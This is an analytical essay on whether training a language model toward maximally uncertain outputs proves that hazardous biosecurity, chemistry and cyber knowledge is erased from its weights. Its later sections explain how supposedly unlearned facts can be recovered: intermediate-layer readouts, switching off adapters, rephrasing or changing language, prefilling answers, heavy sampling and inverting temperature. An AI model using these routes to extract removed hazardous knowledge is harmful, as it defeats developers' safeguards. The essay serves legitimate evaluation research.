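# Can maximal output uncertainty certify that hazardous knowledge is gone from model weights?

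## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Much of the early interest came from privacy law, because a model may have memorised personal data that people can demand be deleted under rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The same techniques were later applied to safety. A large language model that learns from much of the public internet picks up facts about pathogens, chemical agents and computer intrusion, and its developer may want those facts removed before other people use the model.

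Some unlearning methods train the model to be maximally uncertain about the forbidden material, so that when asked about it, the model rates every possible continuation as about equally likely. This looks like ignorance, and some researchers interpret it as deletion. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) says that a uniform output distribution implies total uncertainty, "thus achieving thorough erasure".

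### Outputs, activations and weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. Given some text *s*, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write this next-token distribution as p(· | s; θ). The θ stands for the weights, or parameters, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. To produce an answer, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

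Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output distribution. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) writes a model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input into the activations of the second-to-last layer and g, the prediction head, turns those into an output. Someone looking for a piece of knowledge can therefore examine the output distribution, the activations, or the weights that produced both.

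### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% has an entropy of 2 bits, which is the maximum. A model that gives two options 50% each and the others 0% has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that gives one option 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. The maximum is much higher for a whole vocabulary, at about 15 bits for an even distribution over 32,000 tokens.

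Many papers refer to closeness to the uniform distribution instead of high entropy, but the two are equivalent. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between a prediction over C outcomes and the uniform distribution as log C − H, where H is the prediction's entropy. Reducing the divergence to zero therefore raises the entropy to its maximum.

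Entropy describes a single distribution, whereas mutual information measures how many bits one random quantity reveals about another. It is zero when the two are independent. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Somebody who finds both years equally likely is missing one bit. A model's weights carry that bit if inspecting them would reveal the year, and they carry none of it if, apart from the randomness of training, they would have come out the same had the true year been 1949. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is based on this idea.

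The entropy of a model's output doesn't determine how much the output reveals about the right answer. A model that puts 97% on option B for every question has low entropy, but its output reveals nothing about which option is right. If a model instead gives 28% to the right option and 24% to each of the other three every time, its entropy is 1.997 bits out of a possible 2, yet anyone who takes its top choice gets every question right. Whether an entropy near the maximum is near enough depends on whether the small remaining differences in probability correlate with the right answer.

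### The inference

Published versions of the claim differ in strength and in whether they make uncertainty a necessary or a sufficient condition of forgetting. *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* (2025), which is about classifiers, not language models, states that "true forgetting requires maximum uncertainty in predictions". Taken literally, that makes uncertainty a necessary condition. A certificate needs a sufficient condition, and Zhai and colleagues' sentence about erasure does treat uncertainty as sufficient. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) makes the more careful claim that raising the entropy approximates the behaviour of a model that never acquired the knowledge.

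*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) turns the idea into a pass-or-fail test. The procedure generates 256 tokens in response to an input, samples 32 positions, and scores how close the distributions at those positions are to uniform. The threshold is 5.0. By the identity above, the score is the average entropy. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in machine-learning code, 5.0 is the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 150 tokens, so a model can pass while giving almost no probability to most of its vocabulary. In practice, the responses that pass are almost always gibberish.

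Spelled out, the reasoning from uniform outputs to clean weights goes like this:

1. On the forbidden queries that the developers tested, the model's output distribution is uniform or close to it.
2. So on all forbidden queries, tested or not, its outputs are uninformative about the right answers.
3. So its weights hold little of the forbidden content.

The opening line reports a measurement that anyone who can see the output probabilities can check. Extending it to *all* forbidden queries means generalising from a sample. That sample may be a few thousand questions in one format, while a user can rephrase, switch languages, or bury the question in a long conversation. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) warn in *TOFU* that an unlearning algorithm might change the outputs only around particular queries and so create "a false promise of unlearning".

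There is some evidence, however, that the effect of unlearning generalises, though only to new questions of the same kind in the same multiple-choice format. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, set aside 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

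Testing more queries yields only more observations of a model's outputs, so inferring what its weights contain requires a further principle that connects the two. Li and colleagues draw this inference cautiously from accuracy scores, writing that models that score low on their questions "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". A developer who wants a certificate needs a stronger conclusion, because a certificate is a statement proved for every reader or attack in a named class.

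### Two pictures of ignorance

To judge whether a model is ignorant of something, researchers need an ignorant model to compare it with. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the usual aim, which is for the unlearned model to behave like a model trained only on the retain set. The model trained only on the retain set is called the retrained reference. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models, and *Erased, but Not Gone* defines the reference as a distribution over training runs for this reason.

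Retraining is also, by definition, the best unlearning method, but it is expensive. Yuan and colleagues point out that it is also hard to find everything that bears on the target in a corpus as big as a large language model's, so even someone who could afford to retrain could not easily build the right retain set.

A maximally uncertain model imitates a randomly initialised network, which has had no training and so guesses evenly among all tokens. Yuan and colleagues chose this target partly because a trained model's behaviour on material it has never seen is messy. When they asked a model trained on some invented authors about other invented authors it had never seen, it gave fluent, plausible answers that were often wrong; a second language model, GPT-4o, classified 74% of them as hallucinations. Flat output has some justification as a design choice, because a confident falsehood can mislead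 people, but the model in this experiment did not produce it when asked about unfamiliar material.

For privacy, the mismatch can be a failure. If a model is abnormally bad at predicting a text, an observer can infer that someone altered the model to forget it, and therefore that the text was in the training data. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this over-unlearning and penalises it. A developer worried about weapons has less reason to care who finds out that the model once had the knowledge.

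### Benchmarks

Most of the experiments on this question use one of a few public test sets.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the benchmark closest to the safety concern. Li and colleagues assembled 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions serve as proxies by covering precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and the team removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average. In the team's experiments, unlearning lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

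The scoring counts whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. A score near 25% therefore doesn't show that the model's output distribution is uniform. A model that always picks C with total confidence will also score near 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread over the four letters.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, gives researchers more control over what a model has learned but is less realistic. Maini and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned language models on the result. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset.) The task is to make a model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model can have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. Researchers can therefore produce a retrained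 reference with little compute by fine-tuning the original model again without the authors to be forgotten.

The benchmark's "forget quality" score depends on that reference. For each question, it computes the ratio between the probability of several wrong answers and that of a reworded right one. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with their distribution in the reference. A high p-value means the test detects no significant difference. WMDP, which concerns knowledge from the original training run, has no such reference, so chance accuracy serves as the comparison instead.

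MUSE uses real text, with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as its forget sets. Lee and colleagues score an unlearned model on six criteria, including whether it still reproduces passages word for word, whether it can still answer questions about them, and whether an observer can detect that the text was in the training data. They tested eight unlearning methods. Most reduced word-for-word recall and question answering to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage on the detection test. TOFU and MUSE remain in use, and Zhai and colleagues evaluated their entropy-based method on both.

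### Methods

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text it sees. *Gradient ascent* instead raises the loss on the forget set. Used alone, it tends to ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues found that general performance soon fell to zero and the outputs turned to gibberish. *Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities.

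Zhang and colleagues propose *negative preference optimization* (NPO) as a remedy. It treats the forget-set answers as examples of bad responses and lowers their probability relative to the original model. The effect fades once an answer has become unlikely. In their theoretical analysis, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

Li and colleagues introduced *RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning), which acts on a model's activations. When the model processes hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction and scales them up, so that later layers can extract little information from them. On harmless text, it keeps the activations close to their original values. RMU produced the Zephyr-7B scores above.

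Entropy maximisation, which penalises distance from the uniform distribution, is the only one of these methods that directly trains for uniform outputs. The others change the shape of the output distribution only as a by-product. An experiment on RMU or NPO can show how much a model's answers may differ from its stored knowledge, but it bears on the claim about uniform outputs only by analogy unless it also measures output entropy.

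### Querying a model and holding its weights

How much it matters whether outputs are good evidence about the weights depends on who has access to the weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in text. Li and colleagues describe an attacker of a hosted model as seeing only output tokens and logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), not activations. The provider can also filter requests, watch for abuse, or quickly replace the model with a corrected one. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which gives them more than text access, but Li and colleagues answer that the provider can always apply unlearning again just before it serves the fine-tuned model.

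An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Whoever has the file can read the activations, edit the weights and train the model further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Li and colleagues write that unlearning before release keeps people from misusing such a model as released. They add that their method does not address relearning, in which someone trains the knowledge back in.

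In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by access. Black-box attackers can only send queries, grey-box attackers also know details such as the model's architecture or that it went through unlearning, and white-box attackers have the weights, gradients and activations. The depth of forgetting they require depends on the content. For copyrighted text, where the harm lies in the model reproducing it, they consider it enough that the model stops doing so under normal prompting. For hazardous knowledge, they apply their strictest standard, which requires the model to be equivalent to one trained without the forget set in both its internal representations and its behaviour.

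A weaker result could be enough for a company that hosts its model. If the model's outputs were uninformative on every forbidden query, users who can only send queries would learn nothing from them, whatever the weights contained. A company that publishes the weights gives users everything the weights contain, without the filters and monitoring that run on its own servers. Open-weight developers therefore most need the inference's conclusion, that the hazardous knowledge is gone from the weights, to be true.

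## How models are trained to be maximally uncertain

### The entropy-maximising loss

Yuan and colleagues take each question and answer in the forget set, join them into one text, and fine-tune the model on that text with a loss that falls as the outputs get flatter. At every position, the model has a distribution P over the K tokens in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P and the uniform distribution, which gives each token a probability of 1/K. Its link to entropy takes three lines to derive:

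KL(P ‖ uniform) = Σ Pⱼ log₂ (Pⱼ / (1/K))

= Σ Pⱼ log₂ Pⱼ + Σ Pⱼ log₂ K

= log₂ K − H(P)

The last line follows because the first sum is −H(P) and the probabilities in the second add up to 1.

Llama 3, one of the models in these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log₂ 128,000, or 16.97 bits. The losses for a few example distributions over that vocabulary are as follows.

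| Distribution | Entropy (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on one token, the rest spread evenly | 0.25 | 16.72 |
| Even over 1,000 tokens | 9.97 | 7.00 |
| Even over half the vocabulary | 15.97 | 1.00 |
| 1% on one token, the rest spread evenly | 16.88 | 0.09 |
| Even over the whole vocabulary | 16.97 | 0 |

If a model puts 1% of the probability on one token and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy is 99.5% of the maximum. But that token is still about 1,300 times as probable as any other, and software that always picks the most probable token would pick it every time. The loss is also averaged over positions, so a text of 40 tokens with 39 perfectly flat positions and one position with 99% on the true answer has a loss of only 0.42 bits.

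Yuan and colleagues add ordinary training on the retain set, and in their main experiments on TOFU (a benchmark of invented authors) they weight the entropy term at 0.1. Unlike most earlier work, they apply the forget loss to the question tokens as well as the answer tokens. When they applied it only to the answer tokens, performance on the retain set became less stable.

The rationale for this training is that a randomly initialised network, which the method tries to imitate, contains nothing about the forget set. This supports the inference that a network without the knowledge will produce flat outputs, but not the reverse. Unlearning starts with a network that already has the knowledge and trains it to produce flat outputs, so those outputs don't prove that the knowledge is gone.

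In the paper's sample outputs, the randomly initialised network repeats the Portuguese word "depois" when asked for the book titles of an invented author, and the unlearned one repeats a single Cyrillic letter. Random draws from an even distribution over tens of thousands of tokens would almost never produce the same token twice in a row, so the software presumably chose the top-ranked token each time. The small differences in probability that put each network's repeated token on top must have been stable from one position to the next. Even a very flat distribution has a ranking, though nothing in this sample suggests that the differences carry the answer.

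### Later variants

Pure entropy maximisation slows down as the output distribution nears uniformity, because the gradient on each logit becomes roughly that logit's distance from the mean logit divided by the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this gradient is almost zero. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) avoids the slowdown by flattening the logits directly. Its loss is the squared gap between the largest logit and the mean logit. This loss is zero only when all the logits are equal, and its gradient on the largest logit is about twice the gap, whatever the vocabulary size.

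They also prove a bound. If the gap is at most δ and the vocabulary has V tokens, the highest probability in the distribution is at most

1 / (1 + (V − 1) · exp(−δV / (V − 1)))

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a gap of 1 limits the top token's probability to 0.002%, a gap of 5 limits it to 0.12%, and a gap of 10 allows nearly 15%. The bound holds at any position where the gap has been measured, but it applies only to the output at that position.

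Entesari and colleagues also set a limit on how much worse the model may get on the retain set, and minimise the forget loss within that limit. Their method raises the weight on the retain loss while the model is over the limit and lowers it while the model is under, whereas Yuan and colleagues add the two losses together with a fixed weight.

Zhai and colleagues flatten much less of the output. Gradient ascent and related methods lower the probability of the true token without controlling where that probability goes. It may move to a synonym, leaving the distribution as peaked as before. To prevent this, Zhai and colleagues pull the K highest logits towards a common value, where K is now small and the candidates are chosen in advance from the original model's predictions. They do this only on the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, and the rest of the phrase gets no training signal.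 A separate term keeps the predictions for ordinary words close to those of the original model.

They reason that if the model no longer produces the first tokens of an answer, it won't produce the rest. That is plausible when a user just asks a question. But a user who supplies the opening of the answer skips the flattened positions, and the loss doesn't directly change the predictions that follow. Their statement that maximum entropy means "thorough erasure" refers to a distribution that is flat over the whole vocabulary, which this method isn't designed to produce.

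*What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026) also limits the flattening to tokens that carry knowledge, and approximates the entropy from the top few candidates. The approximation is close because both the original and the unlearned model put most of their probability on a small set of tokens at those positions. The loss is based on the principle that a model that has forgotten has *higher* entropy than one that has memorised, which is a much weaker claim than that its entropy is at the maximum.

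Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, object that earlier entropy losses keep pushing on tokens that are already nearly flat, which disturbs the rest of the model for no benefit. They clamp the loss. For each token it is

max(0, τ · log V − H)

where τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches τ times the maximum, the loss for that token is zero and so is its gradient. In a test on the Harry Potter books, removing the clamp lowered the score for retained knowledge from 0.658 to 0.604 and left slightly more of the forgotten material behind.

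The threshold τ determines how flat the output distribution must be. Suppose τ is 0.9 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. A distribution that gives 13% to the right token and spreads the rest evenly passes, although the right token is about 19,000 times as probable as any other. Training may not produce such a distribution, but if it did, the clamped loss would do nothing to change it.

### Erased or bypassed

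All these losses depend only on the model's outputs. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs on the forget set have the same forget loss, even if one no longer contains the answers and the other still contains them but has a change late in the network that keeps them from reaching the output. The retain loss is also computed from outputs, so it doesn't separate the two cases either. Which one a developer gets depends on where training happens to stop.

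There is some reason to expect training to stop early. Developers want to preserve the model's other abilities, and the easiest way to do that is to change little. Zhai and colleagues explicitly aim for "minimal necessary perturbation". The clamp in BLADE stops flattening the output for a token as soon as it is flat enough. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that this is why their method is vulnerable to relearning. They think training moves the model to a point that is "just sufficient" to remove traces at the token level.

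BLADE is also an unusually clear example of knowledge being bypassed. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains an adapter, two small matrices B and A whose scaled product is added to W₀. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the adapters have about 0.2% as many parameters as the full model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list being able to restore the original model by switching the adapters off as a practical benefit. With the adapters on, the outputs on the forget set are close to flat, but W₀ still contains everything it did before.

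A company that released the adapters as separate files would also be releasing the original model. If it merged them into the weights first, they could no longer be switched off, but every output and the loss would be the same. Yuan and colleagues criticise other kinds of unlearning for needing to keep the original parameters. In BLADE's own tests, letting training change all the weights removed more of the forget set but cut the retained-knowledge score from 0.658 to 0.306, so the version that leaves the original weights alone scores better.

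One response is to flatten the token distributions at intermediate layers as well as at the output. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, did this with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate layer's activations by the matrix that normally produces the model's final token scores, giving a distribution over the vocabulary for that layer. They had noticed that a "deleted" answer was often among the most likely tokens at middle layers before it vanished at the last. Their defence maximises the entropy of these distributions at a chosen set of layers and of the final output.

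They tested it on GPT-J, an open language model, by deleting facts with one-token answers, one fact at a time. To make the changes they used two existing editing methods, ROME, which alters a weight matrix in a single layer, and MEMIT, which alters matrices in several. An attempt to recover a fact succeeded if the answer was among 20 candidates. For comparison, they also ran an objective that only lowers the probability of the true answer at the output. On CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements, the recovery rates were:

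| Editing method and objective | Top tokens at intermediate layers | Largest changes between layers | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, lower the answer's probability | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| ROME, maximise entropy across layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |
| MEMIT, lower the answer's probability | 39.2% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| MEMIT, maximise entropy across layers | 34.2% | 39.0% | 50.8% |

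With ROME, the defence worked very well against the kind of reading it targets. It also worked against the method based on changes between layers, which Patil and colleagues had not designed it to stop. But it did not protect against rephrasing, because the training flattened the layers' predictions for only one wording of the question. Other wordings still produced the answer in more than a quarter of cases. Some of these successes may be luck, since 20 candidates cover many of the plausible answers to a question about, say, a country. With MEMIT, the same objective hardly helped at the intermediate layers, and rephrasing worked better against it than against the simpler objective.

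These figures are the clearest evidence so far that training for high entropy, even at several layers, can leave a fact in the weights. They come from edits to single facts in an older model, so the rates may not carry over to large-scale unlearning. The defence also flattens only the token distributions produced by the logit lens, which is one fixed way of turning activations into tokens.

### Whether real ignorance looks uniform

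On TOFU, the retrained reference doesn't produce uniform outputs, as it should if ignorance produced them. GPT-4o classified 74% of its answers as hallucinations, and Yuan and colleagues report that its answers had an average ROUGE score of 0.41 against the true ones, where ROUGE measures how much of the true answer's wording reappears, in order, in the model's answer.

One of their examples shows how a model can score 0.41 without having learned the answer. The question is what the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented writer, do for a living. The correct answer is that her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The reference model answered that her father was a makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. Both occupations are wrong, but the name, the grammar and the words "father" and "mother" all match. A model that has learned how people write about authors can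 predict most of a sentence like this.

In two studies, unlearned models also scored as knowing less than reference models retrained without the data to be forgotten. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' TOFU experiments with a small Llama model, the task was to forget 1% of the authors. The retrained model gave the true answers a probability of 0.166 and had a ROUGE score of 0.414, compared with 0.002 and 0.038 for BLADE. The paper describes the retrained model as an upper bound, yet its composite score, which rewards low values on both measures, is 0.655 for the retrained model and 0.808 for BLADE. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, Entesari and colleagues' method scored 0.914 for forgetting and the retrained reference 0.694, but a language model acting as judge rated the method's fluency at 7.8 out of 10 and the reference's at 9.7.

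Yuan and colleagues tracked TOFU's forget quality score, which tests whether a model's preferences between right and wrong answers match the reference model's, over five passes of entropy training. After the first pass, the model still gave the true answer about Hsiao's parents word for word, and the p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹³. After the second, the answer was gibberish and the p-value was 0.29, above the usual threshold of 0.05. After the third, the p-value fell back to 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The probability of the true answers falls throughout training, and it happened to be near the reference model's level at the end of the second pass before falling further.

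Less flattening seems to bring a model closer to the reference. Zhai and colleagues compared their local method with Entesari and colleagues' method, which flattens the whole vocabulary, on the task of forgetting 5% of the authors. On Llama-2-7B, the p-value for forget quality was 0.71 for the local method and 0.002 for the whole-vocabulary method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller (0.92 against 0.52), and both methods passed.

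Image classifiers show the mismatch even more clearly. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* reports tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A network retrained without a random tenth of the training images still classified about 94% of those images correctly, because it had learned the classes from the others. Uniform outputs would therefore be a poor match for that network's behaviour. Networks trained towards a uniform target still classified roughly 99% of the forgotten images correctly. Either their outputs never came close to uniform, or they became nearly uniform with the correct class still ranked highest.

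Some researchers use other targets for this reason. The CIFAR-10 experiments also included a target made from the network's average prediction on held-out images. With a tenth of the data to forget, this target brought the network slightly closer to the retrained one than the uniform target did, with an average gap of 2.2 percentage points compared with 2.5. With half the data to forget, the uniform target came closer, with an average gap of 6.8 points compared with 9.2. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) constructs a target distribution for each position in the forget-set answers and trains the model to match it. The aims, according to its title, are less private information and a smaller shift in the model's distribution.

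### Traces that unlearning leaves

Observers can notice if an unlearned model behaves unlike any normally trained one. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect whether a model had undergone unlearning, using either its written answers or its internal activations just before the logits. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate even when the questions were unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. Its traces begin in intermediate activations and spread through the later layers.

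Detection is simpler on questions about the forgotten material itself. The conference slides by Chen and colleagues show that Yi-34B's answers before and after RMU unlearning separate clearly by how much probability GPT-2, a much older model, assigns to the text. Output statistics are also enough to identify whether a given piece of data was in the forget set. Someone who doesn't know what a developer removed could therefore question the model on many topics and see where its behaviour changes. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that an adversary may still be able to infer which targets the developer unlearned, even when nobody can retrieve the knowledge.

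Chen and colleagues worked with RMU and NPO, neither of which trains for uniform outputs. An entropy-maximised model should be even easier to identify as unlearned, at least on the forgotten topics. Anyone with access to its token probabilities can compute the entropy directly, and the gibberish is visible even without them. A model that makes up a plausible answer, as the retrained reference does, gives no such signal.

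Traces of unlearning matter for hazardous knowledge as well as for privacy, because anyone who downloads the model and finds them can infer that there may be something to recover. Chen and colleagues describe this as a new risk of reverse-engineering the forgotten information.

### The case for a uniform target

The uniform target is still a reasonable choice for training. It needs no extra data or retrained reference model, and it is the same for every topic, so the developer doesn't have to decide what an ignorant answer about a given subject would look like.

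The loss is also bounded between zero and log K, whereas the loss that gradient ascent increases has no upper limit. On the task of forgetting 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors, Yuan and colleagues' method kept a utility score of 0.75, against 0.55 for NPO and zero for gradient ascent, each combined with training on the retain set. It stayed stable through nine successive rounds that each removed another tenth of the data. When they used it to make a Llama 3 model forget 20 real people, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, went from 51% to 49%. With both versions of NPO they tried, accuracy fell to zero.

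Flat outputs avoid confident falsehoods, which can also hurt the person who asked to be forgotten. Yuan and colleagues point out that if others believe and spread a false description of that person, the person may have to reveal the true facts to correct it.

A model that resembles the reference can still reveal correct answers, whereas an entropy-trained model that produces gibberish does not. On the task of forgetting 1% of the authors, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.92, a near-perfect match to the reference, but the correct answer could still be inferred from the model's output for more than 27% of the questions. When asked about an invented novelist, another NPO model correctly named one of his books, "The Breath Between Waves".

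The strongest point in favour of flattening may be how it compares with training models to refuse. Yuan and colleagues also trained models to answer forget-set questions with phrases like "I don't know". On the 5% task, their best refusal method reduced the ROUGE overlap with the true answers to 0.03, which looks like successful forgetting. But when they fed the model the true answer one token at a time, it gave each correct next token an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.016 for the entropy-trained model. Someone who could see the probabilities, or who supplied the first words of an answer, would therefore extract far less from the entropy-trained model than from the refusal-trained one. Still, 0.016 is about 500 times the probability that a flat distribution over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give, although common words such as "the" may account for much of the difference.

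## What a uniform answer to the tested questions rules out

Suppose a model gives exactly 25% to each of the four options on every hazardous question its developer tests. The four numbers are the same whichever option is right, so no amount of sampling or calculation can recover the answer from them. This is true however the model works, but only for the queries that produced the uniform output. The same model might still answer correctly if someone asks whether option B is right, or asks the question in French. Training hardly ever produces exact uniformity, so developers usually have to interpret nearly uniform outputs.

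### Nearly uniform outputs

A model could give 25.3% to the right option and 24.9% to each of the other three on every question. Its entropy would be 1.999965 bits, less than 0.00004 bits below the 2-bit maximum. WMDP counts only the top-ranked letter, which is always right here, so this model would score 100%, the same as a completely confident expert.

Someone who receives an answer sampled from the distribution learns far less. If each option is equally likely to be right, the information that one sample carries about the answer equals the shortfall in entropy:

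I = log₂ 4 − H = 2 − 1.999965 = 0.000035 bits

A user who can sample often enough will still find the answer. After n samples, the right option leads each wrong one by 0.004n on average, and the standard deviation of that lead is about 0.71√n. For the right option to be the most frequent of the four 95% of the time, its average lead must be about 2.06 standard deviations, which takes roughly (2.06 × 0.71 / 0.004)², or 130,000 samples.

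| What the user sees | Chance of finding the right option |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 25.3% |
| The most frequent of 1,000 sampled answers | about 32% |
| The most frequent of 130,000 sampled answers | about 95% |
| The top-ranked option, or the exact probabilities | 100% |

The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap in probability between the right option and the others. If the model puts 28% on the right option and 24% on each of the others, about 1,400 samples are enough.

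If a provider shows only sampled text and limits how often people can ask, a nearly uniform output hides the answer almost as well as a uniform one. Showing the probabilities removes that protection unless they are rounded coarsely enough. All four options show 0.25 at two decimal places, but a third decimal place reveals the answer.

Temperature scaling, a standard operation, produces outputs like these by dividing all the logits by the same number, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a classifier's output and never changes the ranking of the options. A model that gives 97% to the right option and 1% to each of the others becomes the nearly uniform model above at a temperature of about 287. Raising each of the four probabilities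 to the 287th power and rescaling them to add up to 1 recovers the 97%, so the change can be reversed from the outputs alone.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove that, of all distributions with a given entropy, the temperature-scaled one is the closest to the original. So if a training method reached an entropy target while changing its forget-set outputs as little as possible, the right answer would stay top-ranked. Real unlearning losses don't penalize distance from the original outputs on the forget set, and training may well scramble the ranking. A developer can't tell from the entropy whether it has, but can find out by also reporting how often the top-ranked option is right.

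### Scores below chance

Once the ranking matters, a very low score is as suspicious as a high one. If a model never picks the right option, the user can rule out whichever option it picks. That leaves three possibilities instead of four, a leak of log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 = 0.415 bits per question. If the model always gives the right option the *lowest* probability and the user can see the probabilities, the leak is the full 2 bits.

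More generally, suppose a user sees only the model's top choice, the model is right with probability a, and its errors fall evenly on the other options. The leak is then

2 − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3

where h(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a. This is zero only at a = 25%. At 63.7%, the score of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning, it is 0.48 bits. A model that scored 0% would leak almost as much. To exploit this, a user would have to know that the model avoids right answers, but a few questions with known answers would be enough to find out.

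A raw score below 25% can also have a harmless cause. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The model scored 14.3% when anything other than one of the four letters counted as wrong. But it answered with a letter on only about 470 of the 1,273 questions, and it got about 182 of those right, where guessing would get about 118. On the remaining questions, its ranking of the four letters was no better than chance. The difference between the two groups isn't visible in the usual score, which uses the ranking on all questions and was 30%. Unlearning may have affected some questions less than others, and whether the model answered with a letter happened to show which.

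Open-ended questions have no fixed chance level, so the unlearned model has to be compared with the retrained reference. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured the probability that models give to true answers, on a scale where 0% removal is the model before unlearning and 100% is the reference. Gradient difference averaged 110.5% removal when both question and answer were in a language other than the one used for unlearning, meaning it had made the true answers less likely than they are for a model that never saw them. Someone with both models could look for plausible answers that the unlearned one rates oddly low.

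### What 1,273 questions can show

Suppose a model passes all 1,273 of WMDP's biology questions. Passing has to mean something like staying within a stated distance of uniform, rather than giving a wrong letter, since an ignorant model picks the right letter a quarter of the time. Choosing that distance brings back the problem of small differences.

If the true failure rate on similar questions is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

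p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 1,273, the bound is 0.24% at 95% confidence. To lower it to one in a million, the developer would need about three million questions.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says they should also ask how thorough the detection methods were. For unlearning, the corresponding worry is that the questions aren't a random sample of what people might ask. Experts wrote WMDP's questions, and questions on related topics are likely to pass or fail together, which makes the effective sample smaller than 1,273.

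Even with a perfect random sample, the bound applies only to the *average* failure rate. A model could have kept everything about one narrow topic. If that topic made up one in a thousand of the possible questions, a random test of this size would miss it 28% of the time. Someone looking for hazardous information doesn't ask random questions and may want to know about exactly that topic.

### Other wordings

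The bound doesn't cover questions of a different kind, and small changes can make a question different. Skow and colleagues taught models facts about invented people in one language, made them unlearn those facts in the same language, and tested the models in 174 combinations of language and script. In one example, unlearning with Hindi questions written in Latin letters reduced the probability of the true answer to one such question from 0.538 to less than 0.001. For the same question in Hindi's own script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

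Across the benchmark, fewer than 20% of the alternative combinations of question and answer language closed the gap to the reference as fully as the trained combination did. This may be partly because the protocol stops unlearning once 95% of the gap has closed in the trained language. More training might have closed the gap in more combinations, but with more damage to the rest of the model.

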